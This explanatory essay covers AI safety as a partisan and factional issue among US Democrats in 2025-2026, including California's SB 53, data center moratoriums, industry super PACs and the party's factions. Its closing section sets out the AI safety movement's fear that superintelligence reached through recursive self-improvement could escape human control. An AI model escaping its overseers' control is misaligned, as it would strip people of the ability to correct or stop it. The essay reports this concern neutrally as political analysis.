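# AI Safety and Factional Politics in the Democratic Party

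## What would make AI safety a partisan or a factional issue?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from highly capable artificial intelligence, such as people losing control of a system or using one to help make mass-casualty weapons. For years it was a subject for researchers and a few philanthropists, but in 2026 it became a campaign issue in the United States. Companies that build AI, and people who fear what those companies are building, spent tens of millions of dollars on congressional elections. Much of the argument took place inside the Democratic Party, where supporters of safety rules, left-wing populists, unions and centrists friendly to the technology industry all tried to set the party's position. Whether this is a dispute between Democrats and Republicans, a dispute among Democrats, or neither depends partly on the evidence and partly on how "AI safety" and "partisan"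 are defined, since both terms have several meanings.

### Three agendas under one name

AI safety in the strict sense concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the companies that build them. A typical safety policy is a duty to report. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework showing how they apply national and international standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). It also protects employees who disclose serious dangers. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is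 California’s AI safety law*. The law does not address electricity bills or what chatbots say to teenagers.

Harm to teenagers falls under a second agenda, technology accountability, which aims to hold technology companies answerable for present harms through antitrust, privacy, child-safety, labor and liability law. Two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companies that offer chatbots to monitor conversations for signs of suicidal thinking and take steps to prevent self-harm (CalMatters, 2025). He vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have kept AI companions away from children unless the product was "not foreseeably capable" of conduct such as encouraging self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *Newsom sides with tech lobby in AI companion standoff* treated the veto as largely a win for the industry's lobbyists.

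AI populism is the view that AI is a project of a wealthy elite imposed on ordinary people, who should resist it. The writer Jasmine Sun, in jasmi.news' *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), stressed that people who hold this view do not much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them personally. They object to who is pushing the technology, and on whom. Their best-known demand is a data center moratorium, a temporary ban on building new data centers, the facilities that house the computers AI runs on. (Plenty of people oppose a data center because of their electricity bill or their water supply and hold no theory about elites at all, so support for a ban is a rough measure of populism at best.)

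Newsom has been more cautious on data centers. In September 2026 he signed seven bills on the industry's electricity costs and water use, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills to regulate data center industry, criticizes Trump for inaction* (2026). By then dozens of California cities and counties had proposed or adopted moratoriums, and 73% of residents polled opposed data centers in their communities. The bills let construction continue. Common Dreams' *Democrats Should Get Behind a National AI Data Center Moratorium*, an opinion piece favoring a national ban, lists Newsom among the governors who resist one. So one Democrat has backed a reporting duty for frontier developers, accepted one child-safety law while rejecting another, and declined to stop data center construction.

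Other combinations exist, such as accountability without the safety agenda. Wimbish and Dayen's *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI* (2026), in the left-liberal magazine *The American Prospect*, ridiculed Democrats who took up a departing Anthropic researcher's warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Wimbish and Dayen wanted the government to use existing laws, and they suspected that the talk of slowing down had more to do with the companies' heavy losses than with safety. The Trump White House published a framework in March 2026 that favored faster permits for data centers and one federal standard for AI but left states room to protect children, as WIBC's *Sanders and AOC Propose Nationwide AI Data Center Freeze* noted.

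The separation predates the current fight. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, published an open letter asking AI labs to pause the training of frontier systems for at least six months. Some of the sharpest criticism came from researchers who study present-day harms, who thought the letter focused on speculative risks and neglected the harm already happening. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas describe the two sides, "AI Ethics" and "AI Safety," as overlapping communities in tension.

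Politicians do combine the agendas, sometimes in one document. In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Democrat of New York, proposed a national moratorium on AI data centers that would end only after Congress had met a list of conditions. Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), an article hostile to the bill, lists conditions including federal review of AI products before release, protection against job losses, union labor on construction sites, local consent, no increase in electric bills, and a share of the industry's wealth for the public. The list mixes safety policies, such as pre-release review, with others, such as union labor, that are not about safety. The announcement from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, refers to "the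 safety of humanity" and, a few lines later, to "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs."

Treating AI safety groups as if they shared one agenda obscures their disagreement about partisanship. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) points out that a widely used tracker of campaign money sorts AI political groups into "pro-innovation" and "pro-safety," and that the second label covers groups with incompatible plans. The Public First network, which has funding from Anthropic, is trying to keep AI safety from becoming partisan. It supports candidates of both parties because its leaders think both must treat the issue as their own. Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together would be glad to make AI a partisan issue. They want to make the industry's money a political liability and make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry.

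### Tests for partisan and factional issues

A partisan issue is one on which the two parties' leaders, and in time their voters, take opposed positions. Leaders come first in this definition because their positions are the easiest to observe, in floor votes, platforms and vetoes. A single outspoken senator does not make an issue partisan. For NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills and found Republicans mostly positive about AI and Democrats mostly critical. These classifications are an uncertain guide to partisanship on AI safety, partly because she moved about a dozen Democrats out of the "critical" column after anxious calls and emails from their offices. A member's attitude to AI in general also need not match their view of a reporting duty for frontier developers.

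Voters have sorted on an issue when knowing someone's view of it helps you guess how that person votes. GZERO Media's *AI will be on the ballot in the 2026 midterms* reported a poll in which 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, which shows no sorting by that standard. Issue ownership is a lasting public belief that one party handles an issue better than the other, so a party can win one election on an issue without owning it. In *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’*, Winsor (2026) argued that neither party had still claimed the fight with the technology companies by September, even though taking on big corporations should be a natural issue for Democrats.

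An issue is factional when organized groups inside one party take opposed positions on it and use money, endorsements or volunteers against each other in contests over nominations or policy. Disagreement alone is not enough, because every party has some. In a Democratic House primary in Michigan, William Lawrence, a co-founder of the climate group Sunrise Movement, made his first advertisement about stopping data centers, while his rival Matt Maasdam, endorsed by the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers, wanted regulation without a pause, according to Semafor's *Sanders-backed progressives try to make AI the new AIPAC*. The race meets the definition for data centers, but it isn't evidence either way on whether Democrats are divided over frontier AI.

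Abortion shows what a fully partisan issue looks like. When the House voted in September 2021 on a bill to write abortion rights into federal law, every Republican opposed it and every Democrat but one supported it. Voters took longer to divide by party, and a person's view of abortion is a much better guide to their party now than it was in the 1970s. Since the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, pollsters have usually found that more voters trust Democrats than Republicans on abortion. Some factional conflict remains among Democrats, but they now disagree little on the issue. Henry Cuellar of Texas, the one Democrat who opposed the bill, won a 2022 primary runoff against a supporter of abortion rights by fewer than 300 votes.

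Trade, by contrast, has long divided Democrats among themselves. President Bill Clinton got the North American Free Trade Agreement through the House in 1993 with 102 Democrats in favor and 156 against. Unions fought it, and more Republicans than Democrats voted for it. Two decades later, President Barack Obama's Trans-Pacific Partnership divided the party along similar lines. Hillary Clinton, who had praised the agreement as secretary of state, came out against it while Sanders was challenging her for the 2016 nomination. Donald Trump was also running against it in the Republican primaries, so trade was dividing both parties.

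That last possibility is plausible for AI. In *The Political Cleavage Rotated and AI Has Bisected It*, the political scientist Saunders (2026) describes the dispute over AI as dividing both parties. Among Democrats, antitrust advocates, Sanders and some unions are on one side and business-friendly figures are on the other. Saunders limits the claim to politicians, policy staff and donors, and leaves open whether voters divide the same way. Scholars also disagree about whether leaders or voters move first when an issue turns partisan. An issue can pass both sets of tests or neither, and AI may pass one set for data centers but fail the same set for frontier AI.

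### Popular but not salient

Salience is how much weight voters give an issue, whichever side they take. Suppose 80% of voters want safety tests for AI models, but nearly all of them choose a candidate based on prices and immigration. A legislator who votes against the tests would lose almost no votes and may gain a donor. The other 20% could even prevail if they care more about the issue.

Support for regulating AI was broad well before the issue carried much weight with voters. *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. But when Ipsos simply asked people what was on their minds, AI and data centers did not come near the top, Alec Tyson of Ipsos told The Verge ahead of the midterms. He said this was because voters have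 room for only a few top issues, and a new one has to be acute to displace another.

Asking people directly about AI reminds them of the issue and tends to produce larger numbers than an open question, which measures what comes to mind unprompted. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, which Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. This is evidence of salience, but it is not directly comparable to the Ipsos answers, and the question combined AI with data centers.

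### Where the fights take place

Voters pick each party's nominee in a low-turnout primary, usually months before the general election in November. In a district that one party always wins, the primary in effect decides who goes to Congress, so a faction with a few thousand committed supporters can have more influence there than anywhere else. California puts all candidates on one primary ballot and sends the top two to November, even if both are Democrats, so a fight within the party can last until Election Day.

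Federal law limits what one person may give a candidate to $3,500 per election in the 2025–26 cycle. It does not limit donations to super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission. Certain nonprofits may also spend on politics if it is not their main activity, and they generally do not have to name their donors publicly. If such a nonprofit gives to a super PAC, the super PAC reports the nonprofit as the donor, and the public may not learn who gave the nonprofit the money.

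The two largest AI networks use both super PACs and nonprofits. Leading the Future, a super PAC with a nonprofit arm, opposes most state regulation. According to Gage, it has reported $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit, though Gage takes that figure from press reports, not a Federal Election Commission filing. Each network has one spending group for Democrats and another for Republicans.

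Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, observed that Leading the Future follows the plan of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. The same spokesman works for both. Fairshake spent about $10 million against Representative Katie Porter in California's 2024 Senate primary, on advertisements that did not mention cryptocurrency. Such advertisements make the tests harder to apply, because voters may reject a candidate without learning that the sponsoring industry's issue was at stake. Heavy spending in a Democratic primary also does not prove that a Democratic faction is behind it, since a super PAC's donors can belong to the other party or to none.

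Most data center fights are state and local because land use and electricity rates are largely decided at those levels. Rules for frontier developers could come from the states or the federal government, and since Congress has passed little, states have gone first. Preemption, a federal rule that overrides state laws on the same subject, would take that power away from them. In 2025 the Senate rejected a ban on state AI regulation, with every Democrat and all but one Republican voting against it, Weigel reported. That December, Trump signed an executive order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Nathan Sanders and Schneier wrote that the order "neutered" the states, but that overstates its effect. A president cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect on January 1, three weeks after the order.

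*Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the Democratic state senator who wrote SB 53, called it "absurd" for Washington to do nothing about AI and tell the states to do nothing either. But Wiener also thought his law would make a good national standard. Someone can want strict safety rules and still prefer a single federal set. A House Republican and a House Democrat have introduced a bill that does roughly this, combining national safety guidelines with preemption of state laws, so a vote on preemption is a poor proxy for a vote on safety.

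### From Biden's order to January 2025

AI did not start out as a partisan subject in Congress. In 2024 House leaders appointed a task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats, which produced a 253-page report with 85 recommendations. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told NOTUS that the task force had been "a really fun experience."

President Joe Biden had already acted on his own authority with an executive order on October 30, 2023, which directed companies training the most powerful models to notify the government and share the results of their safety tests. The order also covered privacy, civil rights and the treatment of workers, so it served both the safety and accountability agendas. A former member of Biden's technology staff who worked on the order wrote in The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats* that it lacked a public mandate because the average American did not yet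 know enough about AI. The order also had no statute behind it, so the next president could revoke it without Congress, and Republicans promised to do so in their July 2024 platform.

That same month Andreessen and Horowitz announced their support for Trump. Elon Musk spent about $300 million on Trump's behalf, according to a paper from Chamber of Progress, a center-left group with technology companies as partners. The paper blames Biden's regulators for driving the industry away through merger lawsuits, a crackdown on cryptocurrency and a refusal to engage. Saunders finds the pattern real but warns that the paper serves its funders' interests. Saunders adds that Kamala Harris, the Democratic nominee, also raised significant technology money, from Reid Hoffman among others. Democrats had no single donor on Musk's scale.

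Some donors shifted their political support, but AI was only one of their reasons. Opposition to AI safety is an especially poor explanation for Musk's shift. He had signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI development, and in August 2024, while backing Trump, he publicly supported SB 1047, which Newsom later vetoed and which was stricter than its successor, SB 53.

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later, he ordered agencies to undo any actions they had taken under it that hindered American dominance in AI.

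## Which Democratic factions disagree about AI, and over what?

When Trump revoked Biden's order, Democrats lost their federal AI policy and had no agreed replacement. Press accounts usually describe the resulting argument as moderates against progressives. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, think this is partly right but expect more than two camps. One party insider told them there was no plan, just "various tribes warring in the dark." Six groups do most of the arguing, and some politicians belong to two or three of them.

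| Group | Harm it stresses | Main remedies | Leading people | Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left populists | Job loss, power of billionaires | Data center moratorium, ban on superintelligence, taxes | Bernie Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Greg Casar | Progressive activists, anti-establishment primary voters |
| Antitrust and accountability Democrats | Corporate concentration, harm to consumers and children | Antitrust suits, liability, investigations | Elizabeth Warren, Lina Khan | Policy advocates, former regulators |
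| Unions | Job loss, or lost construction work | Worker protections, union labor on building sites | Lorena Gonzalez | Members, whose interests differ by trade |
| Safety-law Democrats | Severe harm from frontier AI | Incident reports, independent audits | Alex Bores, Scott Wiener | AI researchers, safety groups and their donors |
| Technology-friendly centrists | Slow growth, Chinese competition | One federal standard, moderate guardrails | Josh Gottheimer, Ritchie Torres, Chamber of Progress | Technology companies, center-left think tanks |
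| Congressional leadership | High electric bills | Protection for ratepayers, hearings | Hakeem Jeffries, Chuck Schumer | The whole caucus |

### What each group wants

Left populists treat AI as part of a long fight between workers and billionaires. On stage with Graham Platner, then a Senate candidate in Maine, Sanders said the function of AI and robotics "is to replace human labor," according to Axios' *Inside the Democratic resistance on AI*. He also fears that people will lose control of the machines. At a congressional hearing, Ocasio-Cortez held up jars of brown water from a Georgia county where Meta had built a data center. Sanders and Casar, the Texas congressman who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, have also proposed banning superintelligence (AI that exceeds human intelligence). In *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, Hashim and Irwin (2026) called the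 ban radical but said it was gaining support.

The evidence about the populists' base is more about economics than AI. According to Brookings' *Democratic insurgents are winning on economics, not culture* (2026), the insurgents who won primaries that year stood out more for working-class populism than for left-wing ideology. They included a firefighter in Pennsylvania and an iron worker in Ohio. In polls, Democratic voters preferred centrism to leftism by wide margins but favored progressive policies on health care and jobs. Candidates endorsed by Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez lost nearly as often as they won, and their wins came disproportionately in progressive strongholds.

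Antitrust and accountability Democrats have the same opponents but prefer to fight them through law. Senator Warren of Massachusetts has long wanted to break up the largest technology companies. Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, challenged their mergers in court. Saunders separates Khan's allies from Sanders because Sanders's critique comes from decades of working-class organizing, and theirs from universities and regulatory agencies. He expects the two wings would use different remedies if they governed.

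Some accountability Democrats care most about children and culture. In The Bulwark's *Dems to America*, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut predicted that AI's cultural and economic impact would be the biggest issue in politics over the next decade. Murphy thought some colleagues held back because they believed, wrongly in his view, that competing with China required a hands-off policy, and others because they feared the industry would spend money against them.

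Unions broadly agree about job loss but have conflicting interests in data centers. Saunders lists the United Auto Workers and the Service Employees International Union among AI's opponents. Construction unions gain work when companies build data centers, which may help explain why the electricians' union endorsed a Michigan candidate who opposed a pause. California labor groups criticized Governor Newsom's executive order on AI and workers, saying that studying the impact was not enough. Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, called a jobs plan from Representative Ro Khanna "way more developed and worker- and job-centered," Axios reported.

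Safety-law Democrats worry most about what frontier models could do. Wiener wrote California's SB 53, and New York Assemblyman Bores wrote his state's counterpart, the RAISE Act. In Congress, Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs have previewed a bill that would create a standard-setting agency and an "emergency switch" for shutting models down. Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*. This group has no mass membership to mobilize, and its influence rests on expertise, donors and broad but shallow public support for testing AI models.

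Technology-friendly centrists say they want guardrails too, but they worry more about losing the industry. Rep. Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey wants rules that protect Americans while keeping the country "the leader in AI-fueled jobs and innovation," according to his office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence*. Horwitz and Freed complain in *Ctrl-Alt-Delete*, written for the center-left group Third Way, that the party's old embrace of innovation has turned into something between skepticism and "downright hostility." Yet Third Way also wants the benefits of AI spread widely and wants companies to be open about how they develop their systems. Its call for openness is close to the approach of a safety law like SB 53, which is mostly about disclosure.

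Democratic leaders in Congress have mostly talked about electric bills. In April 2026, Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, promised to protect ratepayers from the costs of data centers while supporting "innovation excellence," according to *Minority Leader Jeffries* (Barron, 2026). Other senior Democrats were no more specific. When a reporter at a dinner in May asked Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts what Democrats would do differently on AI if they won control of Congress, "even just something small," he replied that they would hold hearings, according to Axios' *Democrats' AI strategy is MIA*.

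### Taxing AI companies to help workers

The factions are closest on economic policy. Warren has proposed taxing AI companies and data centers. Casar and Jacobs introduced a tax program in August 2026 to protect workers from AI. Two Arizona senators well outside the Sanders camp have similar ideas, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Democrats Begin Shaping AI Policies Ahead of 2028 Presidential Race* (2026). Mark Kelly's "AI Horizon Fund" would tax leading AI companies to pay for job training and larger unemployment benefits. Ruben Gallego would tax the technology industry to fund New Deal-style public service jobs for displaced workers.

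Khanna's "Work for America" would hire a million Americans for public works and technology training as a safeguard against automation. Khanna represents part of Silicon Valley and has angered people there by supporting a wealth tax. Saunders treats Bores's bill for an "AI dividend" as a test of whether a candidate can favor both AI and redistribution in a Democratic primary.

Much of the disagreement is over how to spend the money. Kelly's plan assumes that displaced workers can find other private-sector jobs if they get training and some income in the meantime. Gallego and Khanna are less confident about this and would have the government hire some of them.

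Taxing the AI industry is also in some tension with stopping it. A tax on AI companies raises more money as they grow, while a long moratorium on data centers would shrink the tax base. Casar supports both an AI tax and a ban on superintelligence, which are compatible if existing systems can already displace many workers. But a Democrat who expects the tax to pay for a permanent jobs program has a reason to want the industry to do well.

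Some of this may come up early in the new Congress. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees have named AI and data center taxation as priorities, including a rollback of bonus depreciation, which lets companies deduct much of the cost of new equipment immediately. A rollback would raise data centers' tax bills even without a special AI tax, because they are full of expensive equipment.

### Jeffries's AI commission

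The first organized fight was over personnel. On December 9, 2025, Jeffries announced a House Democratic Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, with Ted Lieu of California, Valerie Foushee of North Carolina and Gottheimer as co-chairs. The commission would develop expertise "in partnership with the innovation community," other stakeholders and House committees, according to *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren, 2025). The same day, Sludge (2025), an outlet that covers money in politics, reported that Gottheimer held stock worth up to tens of millions of dollars in technology giants that were pushing to block state AI laws.

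On January 8, the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that tracks corporate influence on government, and eleven other organizations sent Jeffries a protest letter. The signatories objected to leaders "with track records of deferring to Big Tech" (Revolving Door Project, *Letter to House Democratic Leader Jeffries on New AI Commission*, 2026). They wanted Democrats to offer a vision for AI policy before the midterms that broke with Trump's deregulation.

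In response, according to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division*, Lieu said the commission would focus on getting a federal AI standard through Congress, and that he was asking the White House and the industry whether they would rather have rules from 17 states instead. Foushee promised to ensure that every American shared in AI's benefits and cited her record on civil rights and antitrust. An anonymous House Democratic staffer told Axios that simply condemning data centers carried as much political risk as upside, because it could make Democrats look as one-sided as Republicans.

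Labor and civil rights groups then lobbied the commission. The Congressional Labor Caucus (2026) wrote to it in March, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights (2026), a coalition of more than 240 organizations, wrote in July. In May, the co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area, where they met academics, students, educators, labor experts and others (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area*, 2026).

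A month later, the three co-chairs refused to support a draft AI bill circulated by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their critics would not have predicted this. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission Joint Statement on Proposed Discussion Draft on AI* (2026) gave the reason that the draft did not "meet the enormity of the moment." Hashim and Irwin reported in October that many Democrats considered Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act a nonstarter because it would preempt state laws, which is a large part of what the industry wants from Congress.

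This is some evidence against the claim that the co-chairs simply defer to the industry. It isn't conclusive, because they also had a more ordinary motive. Party leaders were angry that Trahan had gone over their heads, and the co-chairs had been working on their own policy. Gottheimer's stock is a conflict of interest whether or not the co-chairs defer to the industry.

### The "techlash trap" and the populist reply

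*Democrats' Techlash Trap*, a 65-page Chamber of Progress paper published in spring 2026, is the centrists' fullest statement of their case. It blames Biden's regulators for driving the tech industry away. Dave Vorland, a former Biden defense official who runs the Chamber's Blue Horizon Project, wrote the paper. According to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Seeks to Bolster Democratic Ties Ahead of 2026 Election* (2025), the Chamber's funders include Apple and Google, and it hired Vorland to repair relations between Democrats and Silicon Valley.

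Vorland summarized the argument himself in CalMatters' *Democrats have lost Silicon Valley* (2026). Many Democrats blamed Facebook for Hillary Clinton's defeat in 2016, and in his view their anger then spread to venture capital, cryptocurrency, AI and technological disruption in general. He argues that this anger won few votes because most Americans like tech products. He wants "pro-innovation progressivism" instead, with competition, consumer protection and guardrails where necessary. His model is the CHIPS and Science Act, Biden's semiconductor manufacturing subsidy program, on which officials worked closely with the industry.

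His report has a good deal of polling behind it, which Saunders lays out:

- In November 2025, the Democratic pollster David Shor found an average net favorability of +34 for the "Magnificent Seven" (Apple, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Nvidia, Meta and Tesla). "Big Tech" as a category scored -2.
- In August 2024, Slingshot Strategies, a Democratic firm, asked voters what the FTC should focus on. Data security had 87% support, a ban on hidden fees 79% and easier cancellation of subscriptions 77%. Suing Meta over its ownership of Instagram and WhatsApp had 29%, and suing to stop Microsoft from buying the game maker Activision Blizzard had 19%.
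- An October 2024 poll by Paradigm, an investment firm that specializes in cryptocurrency, found that 68% of crypto owners were millennials or younger and 48% were not white.

The Slingshot numbers are a problem for Khan's wing, whose best-known merger cases finished near the bottom. They give much weaker support to a general retreat from regulating technology. The most popular items are all regulations, and Khan's FTC adopted rules on both hidden fees and subscriptions. None of the three polls measured views on AI safety. A person can like Google Maps and still want independent testing of Google's most capable models, so the gap between +34 and -2 is weak evidence of what voters want done. The report also cites Harris's 14-point loss among voters without college degrees in 2024, but that loss could have had many causes.

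The populists have replied in two ways. The first is to question their critics' motives and funding. The Revolving Door Project accused the Chamber's chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, of using Harris's defeat to settle scores with Democrats who had obstructed his lobbying. It also noted that Uber's chief legal officer is Harris's brother-in-law and was perhaps her most trusted adviser, which makes the 2024 campaign an odd example of hostility to technology companies. In a separate piece, it argued that Silicon Valley was funding a series of new centrist policy groups to regain influence over the party. Vorland's funding is a good reason to check his numbers, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

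Other populists say the politics have changed. Ami Fields-Meyer, the former Biden adviser, wrote in The Contrarian that Biden's order lacked a public mandate, but he thinks Democrats have one now. He compares the moment to the financial crisis, when in his view the party helped struggling families but failed to turn anger at Wall Street into limits on its power. He wants a few proposals that a president could explain in a State of the Union address, and fewer about matters like Section 230, which shields websites from liability for what users post. Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project argued in August that Democrats could build a lasting majority by refusing to bail out AI companies if the industry collapses (Revolving Door Project, 2026).

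Shor's later work helps the populists more than Vorland. His firm, Blue Rose Research (2026), found in December 2025 that 64% of Americans and 67% of swing voters thought the country was rigged for the elite. In November 2026 he told a Democratic conference in Denver that AI was a rare issue on which voters of both parties embraced regulation (Riccardi, *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*). Both points are compatible with his earlier finding that people like the companies. But together they suggest that Democrats can regulate AI without the consequences Vorland warns about, at least with voters, though donors may react differently.

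### Politicians who do not fit

Saunders bases his claim that AI divides both parties on a map he drew in May 2026, which separates Democrats from Republicans and supporters of AI from opponents. He places Warren and Khan with Sanders and the unions among the anti-AI Democrats. The pro-AI Democrats include Vorland, Torres, the investor Reid Hoffman, Newsom and Bores, and Saunders considers them a minority of the party's policy class. The anti-AI Republicans include Senator Josh Hawley and Steve Bannon, and the pro-AI Republicans include Vice President JD Vance and Marc Andreessen.

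Saunders classifies Democrats by their attitude to the technology, which doesn't show where they stand on safety rules. He places Bores with the pro-AI Democrats, and by that measure the label is defensible, since a dividend from AI is worth more if AI succeeds. But this groups Bores with the industry's allies, even though he wrote a frontier safety law and Leading the Future, an industry super PAC that treated him as one of its main opponents, promised to spend millions against him in his congressional primary. Newsom's placement follows the same logic, as Saunders cites both his veto of SB 1047 and his signature on SB 53. Saunders invites readers to dispute his placements.

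In the spring, Khanna called data centers largely "extractive" but would not endorse a moratorium, a refusal Axios described as his biggest break from Sanders. By August he supported a pause in three presidential swing states, Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, where he said companies had forced the projects on communities. That month he also introduced a "Data Center Bill of Rights," which would let communities reject new centers and would set federal limits on electricity prices. The bill stops short of a national pause, which Khanna has so far avoided endorsing.

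Trahan may be the hardest member to place in a faction. She co-wrote a bill that would preempt state AI laws, as many centrists want. In October she published a draft that would make developers liable for harm their systems cause and would leave state laws alone, as accountability Democrats want. She also plans a bill requiring independent experts to evaluate leading models, which is a standard safety demand. A list of the policies she supports would describe her better than a faction label, and the same is probably true of many members who have only recently started to think about AI.

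### What the 2028 hopefuls would not answer

In August 2026, Axios asked nearly 20 Democrats who might run for president whether they supported Sanders's call for AI executives to "stop building machines that humans cannot control," whether they backed a moratorium on AI data centers, and whether they worried that regulation could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Axios published the results in *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI*.

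About half did not respond, including Harris, Newsom and former Transportation Secretary Pete Buttigieg. Only one person directly answered the question about Sanders's proposal. Nobody endorsed it, and hardly anyone criticized it. The closest to criticism was a comment from Rahm Emanuel, the former mayor of Chicago, who said, "A pause is fine — but then what?" Even Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff declined to comment on halting the technology, though he noted that she leads the data center bill in the House. Khanna replied that he had discussed AI with Pope Leo and thought it should develop in line with the principles of the pope's first encyclical.

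They were more forthcoming about data centers. Only Ocasio-Cortez and Khanna supported a pause of any kind, but others sought a tough position that stopped short of a pause. Kelly's spokesperson said data centers should not be built in communities that don't want them. Aides to Senators Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill to make data centers cover their own energy costs. Murphy's office sent a link to an essay in which he dismissed talk of ethical AI as "just whitewash."

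Candidates' silence on Sanders's question is weak evidence that they oppose him, because he chose the wording and a yes would have committed them to a great deal. The progressive pollster Adam Carlson guessed that they were waiting for the midterm results. He thought the delay was a serious mistake, because Vance could endorse a moratorium first and make any Democrat who followed look late.

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose warning Wimbish and Dayen ridiculed Democrats for taking up, resigned on September 8. Within a day, at least 22 elected officials, mostly Democrats, responded with calls for legislation, according to The Big Picture's *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (2026). They included Illinois Governor JB Pritzker, Kelly, Murphy and Van Hollen. Khanna went furthest, asking for a federal agency like those that oversee nuclear power and aviation, and for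 criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models.

### Since the November election

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on November 3, and the party's left made its demands the next day. Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wrote that the party's first-day agenda should include a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Casar reposted her message with the word "Yes!", according to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*. Abdul El-Sayed, the progressive who won Michigan's Senate race, wants a technical agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration.

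Jeffries, who is in line to become speaker, has other plans for the first weeks. His early votes will concern health care, tariffs and the war with Iran, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Lieu promised public hearings and "reasonable guardrails on AI, and specifically data centers," but only said that Democrats would take up the subject at some point. By December Jeffries's priorities for the first 100 days included a ban on stock trading by members of Congress, food assistance and immigration, and AI was still not among those listed in IBTimes UK's *Jeffries Sets Out Democrats' First Priorities*. (Nobody has settled how the trading ban would treat shares that members already own, which could matter to Gottheimer.)

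Schumer, the likely Senate majority leader, named electricity costs as a priority, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*, which drew on Reuters reporting. Representative Zoe Lofgren of California, who hopes to chair the House Science Committee, wants rules that address the risks without undermining innovation. Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. Investigations are easier than legislation for a divided party because they don't require Trump's signature or agreement on a remedy. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them.

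Among the presidential hopefuls, the governors have shifted most clearly since August. Wes Moore of Maryland has said that humans must remain in control of increasingly autonomous systems. A state advisory committee in California has recommended giving officials the power to limit the development of AI that could cause a catastrophe, though Newsom has not adopted the idea. Josh Shapiro of Pennsylvania, who used to court data centers, now says that responsible policy could require slowing the development of advanced AI until its safety can be established. That is close to what Sanders was asking for in the summer, though the word "could" means Shapiro has not committed to a slowdown.

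## Do progressives and the AI safety movement fear the same things?

As recently as 2025, much of the American left would have found Shapiro's remark about slowing AI down strange. Many left-wing writers thought AI worked too badly to threaten anyone's survival. They saw talk of extinction as a distraction from the harm the industry was already doing, and perhaps even as advertising for its products. The AI safety movement assumes nearly the opposite, that AI will become powerful enough to escape human control.

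The movement's central fear is superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 1997 as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field." An entry on LessWrong, a forum where many safety researchers write, quotes this definition and concludes that people probably could not control such a system. The expected route to superintelligence is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion*, thought that AI was slowly approaching the point where this could begin, but that people could still choose to stop short of it.

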